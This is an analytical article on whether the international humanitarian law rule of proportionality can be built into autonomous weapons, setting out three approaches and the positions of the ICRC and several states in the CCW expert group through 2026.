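# State and ICRC positions on whether proportionality can be programmed into weapons

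## The proportionality rule and three ways a weapon might apply it

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It always forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. An attack on a military target may be lawful even if it will probably kill civilians nearby, but the rule of proportionality forbids it if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military gain.

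An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments, military lawyers and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting international humanitarian law (IHL), have argued for more than a decade about whether such a weapon can satisfy the proportionality rule. The central question is whether a person has to judge each particular attack, or whether people can meet the rule by setting limits and parameters in advance.

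### The rule and its parts

The treaty version of the rule appears in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian objects, or both, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that would fail this test.

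According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The customary rule matters more for these states, because customary law arises from the general practice of states and does not depend on joining a treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, concluded that state practice had established the rule in nearly the same words as the Protocol's, for both civil wars and wars between states. France voted against Article 51 at the drafting conference, arguing that the complexity of paragraph 5 would hamper defence against an invader, but entered no reservation to the provision when it later ratified.

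The harm side of the comparison covers only civilians and civilian objects. It includes indirect effects that the attacker could reasonably foresee, such as patients dying because a strike on a substation cut a hospital's power. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, academic and government experts, nearly all of whom held that every civilian life weighs the same. The experts would weigh objects by their use to civilians, giving a school more weight than a shop.

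The rule counts only "concrete and direct" military advantage, which excludes speculative gains. The value of a real gain still depends on the military situation. The experts in Gisel's report agreed that destroying an identical tank could justify different levels of civilian harm in different conflicts. So a fixed table of target values loaded into a weapon at the factory would be wrong for much of the time it was in use.

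The rule concerns "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, so lawyers assess the decision on the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time, without hindsight. The actual death toll does not by itself show whether the attack complied with the rule. Both the harm and the advantage can be uncertain, so a commander may have to compare a small but nearly certain advantage with a much larger harm that is unlikely to happen.

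### No exchange rate

The treaty does not define "excessive" or set a rate for converting civilian deaths into military advantage. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wrote that the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". The committee considered it clear that an army may not bomb a refugee camp because people inside are knitting socks for soldiers, and that a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune from air strikes. For cases between these extremes, it listed questions it could not answer in general, including what relative values to assign to military advantage and civilian harm, what to count and over what time and area, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians.

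The committee suggested asking what a "reasonable military commander" would conclude. It conceded that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to assign the same values, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. In 2003, the tribunal's judges used a similar test in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

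This standard produces some agreement, at least where the contrast is stark. Gisel cites an example from Israel's High Court in which a sniper is firing from a porch. Shooting back is proportionate even if a civilian is hit, but bombing the building and harming scores of residents and passers-by is not. There is less agreement on closer cases. One expert at the 2016 meeting posed a strike that would kill the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and would damage a nearby school, and saw no straightforward answer. Most of the others thought the law could still work while leaving commanders a margin of appreciation, and several stressed that training gives commanders a shared sense of the outer limits. But others had put the same hypothetical to different militaries and received radically different replies.

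In 2007, on a course for US Army lawyers preparing to deploy to Iraq, Wright asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. The panel included an Israeli military planner and an ICRC legal adviser, and the answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable.

Software that applies the proportionality rule would be hard to test as well as to design, because outside the easy cases there are no agreed correct answers to check it against. Such software might do no worse than commanders do, but it would be hard to show that it did as well.

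### Distinction, precautions and the duty to stop

The rule of distinction governs what an attacker may aim at, and proportionality applies once a target has passed that test. Under Articles 48 and 52 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, attacks on objects must aim only at military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank parked among refugees is a military objective, so aiming at it satisfies distinction, but dropping a large bomb on it may well be disproportionate. Recognising tanks perfectly is therefore not enough for a weapon to comply with both rules.

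Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also give warning where circumstances permit, and prefer the less dangerous of two targets that offer a similar advantage. An attack can violate these requirements even when the expected harm is not excessive, if the attacker could feasibly have reduced it.

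Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty that continues after the decision to attack. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify to whom this must become apparent, an omission that matters much more when no one is watching the weapon than when a pilot is over the target.

The ICTY committee examined a case in which there was very little time to stop an attack. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came into view while the bomb was in flight. The bomb hit the train, as did a second bomb that the crew aimed at the far end of the bridge. At least ten people died. Even on an estimate less favourable to NATO than its own account, the person guiding the first bomb probably had less than seven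 or eight seconds to react. The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and did not find a sufficient basis to investigate the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the second involved recklessness, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

A person guided those bombs while watching a screen. An autonomous weapon can strike much longer after the last human act, with nobody watching the target.

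### From activation to strike

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes how an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of a kind of target. A match triggers the strike. The user chooses the profile and the place and time of activation, but generally does not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when. This description includes weapons without artificial intelligence, such as a landmine that explodes under a vehicle's weight.

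The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends warships, is a more sophisticated example. It was first installed on the USS Coral Sea in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file. Once the crew has put it into operation, the gun can search for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluate and track what it detects, open fire, and assess whether it has destroyed the target. If a person had to decide whether to fire at each incoming missile, the decision could easily come too late. Against missiles and aircraft, the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, a rate that would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds.

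Guns of this type have caused comparatively little controversy. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, notes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that early air-defence systems such as Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that air-defence systems had protected British forces for decades within set control parameters. Operators normally supervise these guns and can stop them.

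The Phalanx does not meaningfully apply the proportionality rule. The Navy's list of its functions includes nothing that estimates civilian harm. Its ordinary use is acceptable because an incoming missile over open sea is plainly military and usually has no civilians near it. People reasoned this out when they designed the gun and decided when to switch it on. That reasoning would be weaker in a crowded harbour. The current version can also engage helicopters and small fast boats, which civilians use too, so the crew's knowledge of the surroundings matters more.

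### Three meanings of "programming proportionality"

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar somewhere in a strip of land twenty kilometres long. The available weapon is a loitering munition, which flies over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its target profile. This one can stay airborne for two hours. Programming proportionality into it could mean three different things.

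A weapon might apply the rule through machine assessment. For example, a munition finds a radar beside an apartment block. Its software estimates how many people are inside and what the warhead would do to them, assigns a value to destroying the radar at that point in the operation, and weighs the expected harm against that value. The munition then either strikes or holds off.

Militaries already use parts of this as aids to human decisions. Technologically advanced militaries calculate expected civilian harm from the munition, the location, the time of day and how built-up or crowded the area is. Some also rank harm and advantage as low, medium or high in a matrix, or assign them numbers, and immediately treat high harm for low advantage as excessive. The experts in Gisel's report valued such tools, but many insisted that the tools should support a commander's decision, not replace it. They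 did not regard the harm calculation as a proportionality assessment, because it leaves out military advantage.

Anticipated military advantage is probably harder to assess automatically than expected civilian harm. The value of destroying a radar, for example, depends on whether friendly aircraft are due in an hour and whether the enemy has a spare. A munition's sensors cannot observe either fact. A commander could load the information before launch, but it might be out of date by the time of the strike.

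Programming proportionality could instead mean giving the weapon a preset casualty threshold. Before launch, someone sets a limit on expected civilian harm, such as two deaths. If the software's estimate is higher, the weapon withholds the strike or refers it to a person. The weapon still has to estimate harm, but it doesn't have to judge the radar's military value or weigh that value against the harm, because the person who chose the limit has already roughly done both. Several militaries already use such thresholds in human-run operations to decide which strikes need a senior commander's approval.

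A threshold differs from the legal test because the amount of harm the law permits depends on the military advantage. Two deaths would be excessive if the radar were already broken, and three might not be if destroying it were decisive. A threshold of zero avoids most of the weighing, since there is no expected harm to set against the advantage, but it relies on the estimate of zero being accurate.

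In the third way, a person judges proportionality before activating the weapon, and operating limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes keep that judgement valid. The commander learns that the residents have left the strip and concludes that a strike on this type of radar anywhere inside it would not cause excessive harm. The commander then restricts the munition to that radar type, that strip, two hours and a single strike. The munition's software does not estimate civilian harm and only has to recognise the radar and stay within the limits.

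The weakness of this approach is that circumstances can change after the commander judges the attack. If families return during the second hour, the judgement no longer fits the facts, and nobody can carry out the duty to cancel unless someone is watching and can call the munition off. A smaller area and a shorter flight reduce the risk. Lawyers also disagree about whether "an attack" means each strike or the weapon's whole operation, and so about what the commander has to judge.

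Much of the disagreement over programming proportionality comes from treating these approaches as one. A diplomat who denies that a machine can weigh lives against military advantage is rejecting machine assessment. Another, who maintains that autonomous weapons can comply with the rule, may be thinking only of operating limits, so the two can both be right. An objection to one approach may also be weaker against another. The difficulty of comparing unlike quantities is a serious objection to machine assessment but has little force against operating limits, because a person makes the comparison. Outdated information is a greater concern for operating limits, since a machine assessment would at least use sensor readings from the moment of the strike.

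A real weapon could combine all three. After distinguishing them, people would still disagree about how closely a human judgement has to fit the strike that eventually happens.

### The forum in Geneva

States have argued about this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the treaty's parties held informal expert meetings on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) from 2014 to 2016, and then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Every party to the treaty may take part in the group, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups may attend. The group works by consensus, which makes agreement slow. In 2019 it agreed that human judgement is essential to ensuring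 that these weapons comply with IHL, but did not settle whether a judgement made before activation is enough. It could not agree on a substantive report for its 2020 session, nor on conclusions in 2021. Since 2024 it has been drafting a common text, which was still under negotiation in 2026.

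## The ICRC: a human must judge every possible strike in advance

The ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons may strike without a person approving each strike, provided that a person has judged every possible strike beforehand. It gives its fullest legal argument for this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and revised in December. The ICRC bases its demand for strict operating limits on who carries the legal duties and on how little the user of such a weapon can know.

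### From human duties to every possible strike

States and armed groups can comply with the law only through people's decisions, and Article 57 expressly assigns some of its duties to those who plan or decide upon an attack. The ICRC concludes that commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether their attacks are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that determination. It holds that a person always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon, in reply to some supporters of these weapons who describe the weapon as making a decision. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's part in it is good enough to rely on. In an executive summary added to the October edition in December, the ICRC states more bluntly that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

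The commander who sends a loitering munition over the twenty-kilometre strip to hunt for a radar must judge proportionality without knowing whether it will find one after ten minutes in an olive grove or after ninety in a village street. In the ICRC's view, this uncertainty causes legal difficulties that are absent, or much smaller, when a person picks a specific target at a specific time and place.

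*Additional Protocol I of 1977* defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. This leaves it unclear whether a weapon capable of several strikes makes one attack or several, and whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when its sensors find a match. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ. In its view, each engagement of a specific person or object is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Under this interpretation, a munition launched at noon that destroys one radar at 12:20 and another at 13:40 has made two attacks, both of which began at noon.

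If the operation is split into separate attacks, a harmless first strike cannot make up for an excessive second one. An attack that begins at activation is under way throughout the weapon's flight, so the user must keep gathering information where feasible and call the weapon off if new facts would make the strike unlawful. The United States also looks to the moment of activation, though it describes the judgement as one about risk.

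The ICRC gives two reasons for choosing activation. One is that people must make the legal assessment and can do so only before activation, because the weapon needs no human intervention after that. This is too strong, because a weapon that needs no intervention may still allow it, and the ICRC itself wants users to supervise these weapons and intervene. Someone watching a video feed could make a sound legal assessment an hour into the flight, so the reason holds fully only when nobody is watching.

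The other reason is a precedent. Under Amended Protocol II to the CCW, several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine, before any vehicle drives over it. This is better support, although the treaty covers only one class of weapon. There is also a practical argument for the ICRC's choice. If the attack began only when the sensors found a match, a commander could claim that there had been no attack to assess when activating the weapon.

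The ICRC concludes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whoever or whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small. For example, a commander could plausibly think through every radar strike that might happen in one empty valley in half an hour, but nobody could do so for a province over a week.

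### Both sides of the balance are uncertain

Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and the user of an autonomous weapon may be unsure of both. The expected harm depends on who and what is near the target at the moment of the strike. A street that is empty at night may be full of children in the afternoon. The ICRC argues that not knowing where or when the weapon will strike significantly constrains the user's ability to form the expectation that the law requires.

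Indirect harm makes this judgement harder. The ICRC counts foreseeable effects however delayed or distant they are. Suppose one of the radars in the strip stands next to a pumping station. Destroying that radar could leave a district without clean water for weeks, while destroying an identical one two kilometres away would not. A commander who does not know which radar the munition will hit has to consider both cases. The ICRC considers cities especially difficult because soldiers and civilians are mixed there and the effects of damage to essential infrastructure spread so widely.

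The military advantage is uncertain too, because it changes as the fighting unfolds, and a weapon that can strike more than once may change it with its earlier strikes. If destroying one radar opens a wide enough gap for friendly aircraft, destroying a second may add little, and civilian harm that was acceptable for the first could be excessive for the second. Limiting the number of strikes therefore caps the damage and also saves the commander from having to assess a long series of strikes in which the value of each depends on the results of the earlier ones.

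### Judging advantage from the attack as a whole

States have long disagreed about how much of an operation to consider when measuring military advantage. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that they measure it from the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts", and the United States takes a similar view in its military manual. On this approach, a strike that achieves little alone can gain value from the larger attack it belongs to. The danger is that if the "whole" can include a campaign or an entire war, nearly any civilian harm will look small by comparison.

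The ICRC accepts that several strikes can form one concerted attack, but insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Whether several strikes by one autonomous weapon belong to the same attack depends on how they are related, for example on whether they all serve to destroy a single composite objective.

Its example is a force that launches loitering weapons against radars as part of a complex air attack on the enemy's air-defence system, an objective with many parts. In assessing each expected strike, the attacker may consider the strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. Destroying one radar of six might achieve nothing by itself, because the other five cover the gap, yet it may be an indispensable step towards blinding the system. If the same weapons destroyed any radars they found, with no common objective, the attacker would have to justify each strike by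 its own separate advantage.

Judging military advantage from the attack as a whole matters more for autonomous weapons than for ordinary ones. The commander cannot know which radar a munition will strike but may have a firm idea of what breaking the air-defence system is worth, so this approach makes it easier to assess advantage in advance. It does not make civilian harm easier to assess, because that depends on who lives near each radar. It also creates a risk of double counting, since a commander could credit each of six strikes with the full value of disabling the system. The ICRC's wording reduces this risk somewhat by keeping a separate assessment for each strike, but it does not explain how to divide the value of the whole among them.

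### What the ICRC says about code

The ICRC does say that some legal assessments are contextual and qualitative, and that programmers could not turn them into "mathematical formulae or numerical values" for a weapon's target profile. The passage is about distinction, specifically whether a person is protected from attack. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to help the enemy is directly participating in the hostilities and is a lawful target during the theft, but one who steals for private gain remains protected. Sensors would record the same movements in both cases.

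Surrender raises the same problem. Some states, including Belgium and France, take a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, take it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to raise it.

In the same part of the paper, the ICRC makes a milder remark that covers objects as well as people. It writes that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" call for values-based assessments that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". This remark is also about what an attacker may aim at.

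When the ICRC turns to proportionality, it repeats neither remark. It argues that the user doesn't know the target, time or place of the strike, and so cannot estimate harm and advantage in specific terms. Its proposed remedy is to narrow the area and the time, which helps a great deal if the obstacle is missing information. The ICRC could have argued instead that lives and military advantage have no common unit, so that no program could compare them, but narrowing the area and the time would not solve that problem.

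Its earlier papers follow the same division. The ICRC (2021) wrote that a person's protection from attack is not suited to standardisation in a target profile. It also warned that a change of circumstances could invalidate the proportionality judgement a user had made at launch. It thought this more likely when a weapon operates for longer, covers a larger area, carries out more strikes or is used in more crowded or changeable surroundings. In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC (2019) likewise said that the consequences of using these weapons are unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and the timing of the strike.

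In a broader report, the ICRC (2019) addressed the question through weapons reviews, the legal checks that states carry out before adopting a new weapon. The reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon's design and method of use will not prevent a commander from exercising the judgement that the law requires, and must otherwise reject the weapon or limit its use. The ICRC also warned that testing cannot simulate how an unpredictable system will interact with changing surroundings. The summary of an expert meeting that the ICRC (2014) held for 21 states and 13 independent experts calls for more caution, because it lists points made by participants, who did not necessarily agree.

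The ICRC's position still excludes a weapon that weighs proportionality for itself, because it holds that a person must determine lawfulness. Without that premise, the test of every possible strike would not be enough to exclude it. If a munition's software were extremely good at recognising when a strike would be excessive, a commander could reason in advance that every possible strike would be lawful because the munition would refuse the unlawful ones. This reasoning would arguably pass the test, but only because the commander had left the machine to determine lawfulness.

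A defender of machine assessment could reply that the commander has still judged whether the software is good enough to rely on, which is one of the judgements the ICRC assigns to people. But the ICRC also considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and software able to weigh lives against military advantage would probably be hard to explain. The case against machine assessment still rests mostly on a principle about who must decide, so the paper offers less to persuade a reader who rejects that principle.

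### Why technical features are not enough

A weapon might have features that reduce civilian harm, such as a timer that switches it off or a sensor that holds back the warhead in some conditions. The ICRC says that having such features, including ones not yet invented, "does not in and of itself" fulfil the user's duty of precaution. A preset casualty threshold appears to be such a feature, so the user could count it as one precaution among others but could not treat it as sufficient.

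Article 57 requires people to take all feasible precautions in the circumstances, and an engineer who installs a device years earlier cannot know what will be feasible on the day of an attack. Someone might be able to telephone the village, wait until dark or send a drone to look first. The ICRC infers from the continuing duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack that instructions issued in advance cannot be sufficient precautions on their own. Operating limits are such instructions, so on this view the user must still take any feasible precautions after launch, even if the limits are well chosen.

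The decision to use an autonomous weapon can itself be challenged under these rules. The weapon's speed or lack of a communications link does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could destroy the same radar and let its operator hold fire when a family walks past, the ICRC thinks the law may require the attacker to use the drone. If the choice is between two autonomous weapons, it may require the one that a person can quickly switch off.

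The duty to prefer a supervised weapon is limited by what is feasible. If enemy jamming would cut the drone's link, using the drone may not be feasible. Resistance to jamming is also one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons, so the duty is weakest in the heavily contested situations where they most want unsupervised ones.

### Does the test ask more than the law asks of artillery or mines?

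No weapon's effects are certain. An artillery crew, for example, cannot be sure who will be near the target when the shell lands, or that it will land exactly where they aimed. The proportionality rule is based on the harm the attacker should expect. If the ICRC's demand to "ensure" the lawfulness of every possible strike required certainty, it would go well beyond existing law and rule out most weapons.

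The ICRC appears to require reasonable rather than absolute certainty. In 2021 it described operating limits as a way for users to be "reasonably certain" at launch that the attack would comply with the law. Its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* asked that users be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". The submission acknowledged that proportionality calls for reasonable expectations, and that existing law does not prohibit all autonomous weapons or necessarily require direct control of the weapon at every stage. The law does require control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Read this way, the test looks like the ordinary law applied to a weapon with more possible outcomes. The user of a loitering munition must consider a whole strip of land over two hours, while the artillery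 crew considers one target over a short flight time.

The ICRC's test does not allow a commander to average the expected harm over all possible strikes, because each strike has to be lawful by itself. Suppose a munition will destroy one radar, which is equally likely to be at any of 50 sites. There are no civilians near 49 of them, but a strike at the last would kill 20 people in an apartment block. The expected harm is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4 deaths, which a commander might well accept for an important radar. Under the ICRC's test, however, the commander has to judge the strike beside the apartment block separately, and 20 deaths for one radar may well be excessive. The commander would then have to exclude that site from the munition's area or not launch at all.

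Artillery crews do seem to average over possible outcomes, since they accept a small chance that a shell will stray onto a house and count it as part of the expected harm. But a stray shell has missed its target, whereas a munition that hits the radar beside the apartment block has done what it was designed to do. A commander who picked that radar by hand would have broken the proportionality rule, and it would be odd if leaving the choice to a sensor made the same strike lawful. This seems a good reason for the ICRC's stricter approach.

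The two approaches will often agree, since the duty of precaution requires the commander to exclude the dangerous site if that is feasible. They differ when it isn't feasible, as when the commander knows that one of the 50 radars stands beside an inhabited building but not which one. The averaging approach would let the commander launch, while the ICRC's test seems to forbid it, unless "reasonable" certainty allows for a one-in-fifty chance. The ICRC does not quantify that phrase in either document.

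Mines can be used to argue both for and against the ICRC's position. The person laying one knows exactly where it will explode but not when, or under whom, and it may stay active for years. Amended Protocol II introduced rules on fencing and monitoring, and limits on how long some mines could remain active. Most states later decided that this was not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned them in 1997. Mines triggered by vehicles remain lawful under restrictions. A soldier who lays one on a road cannot rule out that a bus will reach it before a tank does, so the ICRC's test seems stricter than the law that states have accepted for these mines. The ICRC would reply that mines are autonomous weapons that armies used without tight limits, with unacceptable consequences for civilians.

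Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons will comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC rejected this comparison in 2021. It argued that people remain responsible in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who choose their weapons' targets and people who don't. It maintained that the second group will always find it harder to anticipate the effects, and that autonomy therefore weakens precision. The ICRC's comparison is fair, but its conclusion goes too far, because whether autonomy makes things worse depends on which other weapon the commander would have used. A munition's sensors observe the target seconds before impact, when the commander's information may be an hour old, and the realistic alternative is sometimes an artillery barrage.

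### The treaty rules the ICRC wants

The ICRC has called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. At first it left open whether these should be binding, but in May 2021 it decided that they should. It wants a treaty that bans two classes of weapon and restricts the rest.

The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons. Under the ICRC's 2024 draft, a weapon would avoid this ban only if its user can understand, predict and explain how it will function, in particular what will trigger it, and can predict and limit its effects. The ICRC expects the ban to cover weapons that keep learning after activation and some swarms whose members together behave in unforeseen ways. The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC bases it partly on the difficulty of recognising surrender, injury and civilian status, and partly on an ethical objection to killing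 by machine process.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's 2025 paper proposes a combination of restrictions:

- targets that are military objectives by nature, and no others
- limits on how long the weapon operates and over what area
- limits on scale, including the number of engagements
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- effective supervision as far as feasible, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off, or otherwise a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism

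A military objective "by nature" is an object such as a tank, warship, missile or military radar, whose contribution to the fighting depends little on the circumstances. Other objects become targets through their location, use or purpose, such as a hill, a hotel housing troops, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. They can stop being targets within hours. A civilian lorry that the army borrows to carry soldiers is a target only while it does so, and an identical lorry behind it may be full of fleeing families. The restriction to objectives by nature would also make military advantage easier to assess, but only slightly, because the value of destroying even a tank varies, and it would not address harm to bystanders.

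Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians would help far more. With no civilians or civilian objects present, the only harm left to weigh is indirect, and a commander can usually finish the proportionality assessment before launch. Much of the ICRC's answer is therefore to confine the weapons to places where there is little civilian harm to weigh. Most armies already use them this way, so the restriction is more realistic than it sounds.

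Read literally, the ICRC's rule would forbid an autonomous gun from shooting down missiles over a city, where civilians are certainly present and the gun is protecting them. In 2024, the ICRC had proposed a looser version, with limits on place, time and situation that would, among other things, avoid "concentrations" of civilians. Using a weapon over farmland with a few scattered houses might satisfy that version but not the later one.

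The ICRC acknowledges that much of this goes further than existing law, but states have already used limits on number and duration to regulate weapons that find their own targets. In 1907, they agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if they carry fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

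By August 2026 the GGE had a draft report containing a set of possible treaty elements. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this set a strong and sufficient basis for starting negotiations and urged states to preserve its provisions on human judgement and control. But it said the draft lacked two critical rules, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. The December 2025 version had still included the second.

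The ICRC proposed wording for two rules. The first, a new paragraph, would prohibit developing or using weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. In support, the ICRC added that police forces might adopt such weapons and that criminals and armed groups might acquire them. The second would restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed no new paragraph on proportionality.

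The ICRC wanted the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027. That month the ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*), presented the demand for human control over the conduct of hostilities to the UN Security Council.

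## States that say proportionality cannot be coded

Few states have said outright that software could never apply the proportionality rule. The State of Palestine comes closest. Pakistan, Cuba and a group of mostly Latin American countries take related positions, although some of them object mainly to weapons outside human control, regardless of what those weapons can compute. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, listed Austria's 2023 paper with Pakistan's and Palestine's because all three sought new legal prohibitions, but Austria's paper does not mention proportionality.

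These states and their allies tend not to separate three arguments: that proportionality is a qualitative judgement with no numerical form, that a person must make it however accurate machines become, and that someone must make it close to the moment of the strike. Each is an objection to some way of programming proportionality, but not all of them apply to limits that people set in advance.

### What the states wrote

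Pakistan made the most sweeping claim about machines in its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (8 March 2023). It named proportionality among the principles that armies must uphold, and said that delegating target selection and engagement to machines would be "extremely problematic". It also said that machines, algorithms and software, "regardless of their sophistication", could not replace the human factor or substitute for "singular human judgments and decisions". Pakistan did not explain why a machine could not weigh harm against advantage.

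Pakistan's proposed ban treats the comparison between harm and military advantage as arithmetic. It would prohibit an autonomous weapon that causes incidental harm that "exceeds the direct military advantage anticipated". One quantity can exceed another only if both are on the same scale. The treaty rule does not require a common scale, because it forbids harm that is *excessive in relation to* the advantage. Pakistan also left out the word "expected" and applied the test to a weapon rather than an attack, although the same weapon can be used in both proportionate and disproportionate attacks. This was probably loose drafting. Pakistan dropped the clause in its May 2024 contribution to the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report that collected governments' views. That contribution proposed banning weapons that by design cannot comply with IHL, and described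 human judgement as "intrinsically context sensitive".

The State of Palestine addressed proportionality directly in a working paper dated 3 March 2023. It wrote that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control lack the judgement for "case-by-case balancing tests" in the endlessly changing situations of a battlefield, and "cannot be preprogramed to deal with them". The claim covers only weapons without such control. Palestine wanted users to determine the type of target and the location, duration and extent of the force with reasonable certainty, so its idea of control includes limits set in advance.

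In its May 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, Cuba wrote that the use of lethal autonomous weapons "cannot ensure compliance" with IHL, including distinction and proportionality, but it gave no separate argument about proportionality. Egypt was more cautious about the law in its reply that month, writing that even if someone could program an algorithm to determine what is legal under IHL, it could "never be programmed to determine what is ethical".

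Cuba and Egypt belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Venezuela submitted a *Working paper* (2022) to the GGE on the movement's behalf, but the two replies show that its members differ on whether software could apply the law.

Argentina, six other Latin American states and four states from other regions proposed *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) as an addition to the CCW. It defines meaningful human control as the human judgement and intervention necessary to maintain "human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability" in decisions about using a weapon. This makes human judgement necessary by definition, without explaining why a machine would fail to judge proportionality.

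The 2022 draft would ban weapons that are designed for attacks outside human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL. Read literally, it would permit a weapon that operated outside human control but always obeyed the law, which is what supporters of machine assessment hope to build. The sponsors probably did not intend this. In 2024, a partly different group of sponsors summarised a revised draft for the UN Secretary-General and treated the lack of human control as sufficient for a ban. They also wanted a person to be able to make moral and legal judgements about whether an attack's effects were acceptable. Costa Rica, one of the sponsors, wrote separately of these weapons' "limited ability to make context-specific decisions", a limitation that better technology could remove.

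Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) says that people who authorise an autonomous weapon must understand what will trigger it and assess the place where they will use it. They must also set limits in advance on its duration, area and number of engagements, as far as needed to make informed legal judgements about the likely results. In remarks at informal consultations, Austria (2025) said that such limits help "to link human intent with the outcome of any use of force".

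### A judgement with no numerical form

The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so programmers have none to encode, but neither Pakistan nor Palestine makes this argument. Palestine bases its case on the number and variety of situations, as Human Rights Watch had done four years earlier. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty told the GGE in March 2019 that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human judgement to weigh harm against advantage in "ever-changing and unforeseen combat situations".

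One reply is that commanders already use casualty estimates and scores as aids, so software can do part of a proportionality assessment. But a commander still has to decide whether the target is worth the estimated deaths.

A better reply from supporters of machine assessment is that software may not need a formula. Developers could train a program on many past decisions, and it might learn to imitate good commanders without anyone specifying how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. Developers also would not have to list every situation in advance, because such programs can generalise to cases outside their training data, though not always reliably. But such a program would be hard to train and test because close cases have no agreed answers.

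Palestine gives a further answer elsewhere in its paper. It wants developers to avoid artificial intelligence and machine learning in these weapons, because users could not understand such software well enough to predict and control what it does. Together, Palestine's two points create a dilemma for machine assessment. People can explain software that follows written rules, but those rules will not cover every situation. Although software that learns from examples may cover many more, people may be unable to explain its output. This difficulty is serious, but it would shrink if developers found reliable ways to explain that output, so it cannot support a claim about machines "regardless of their sophistication".

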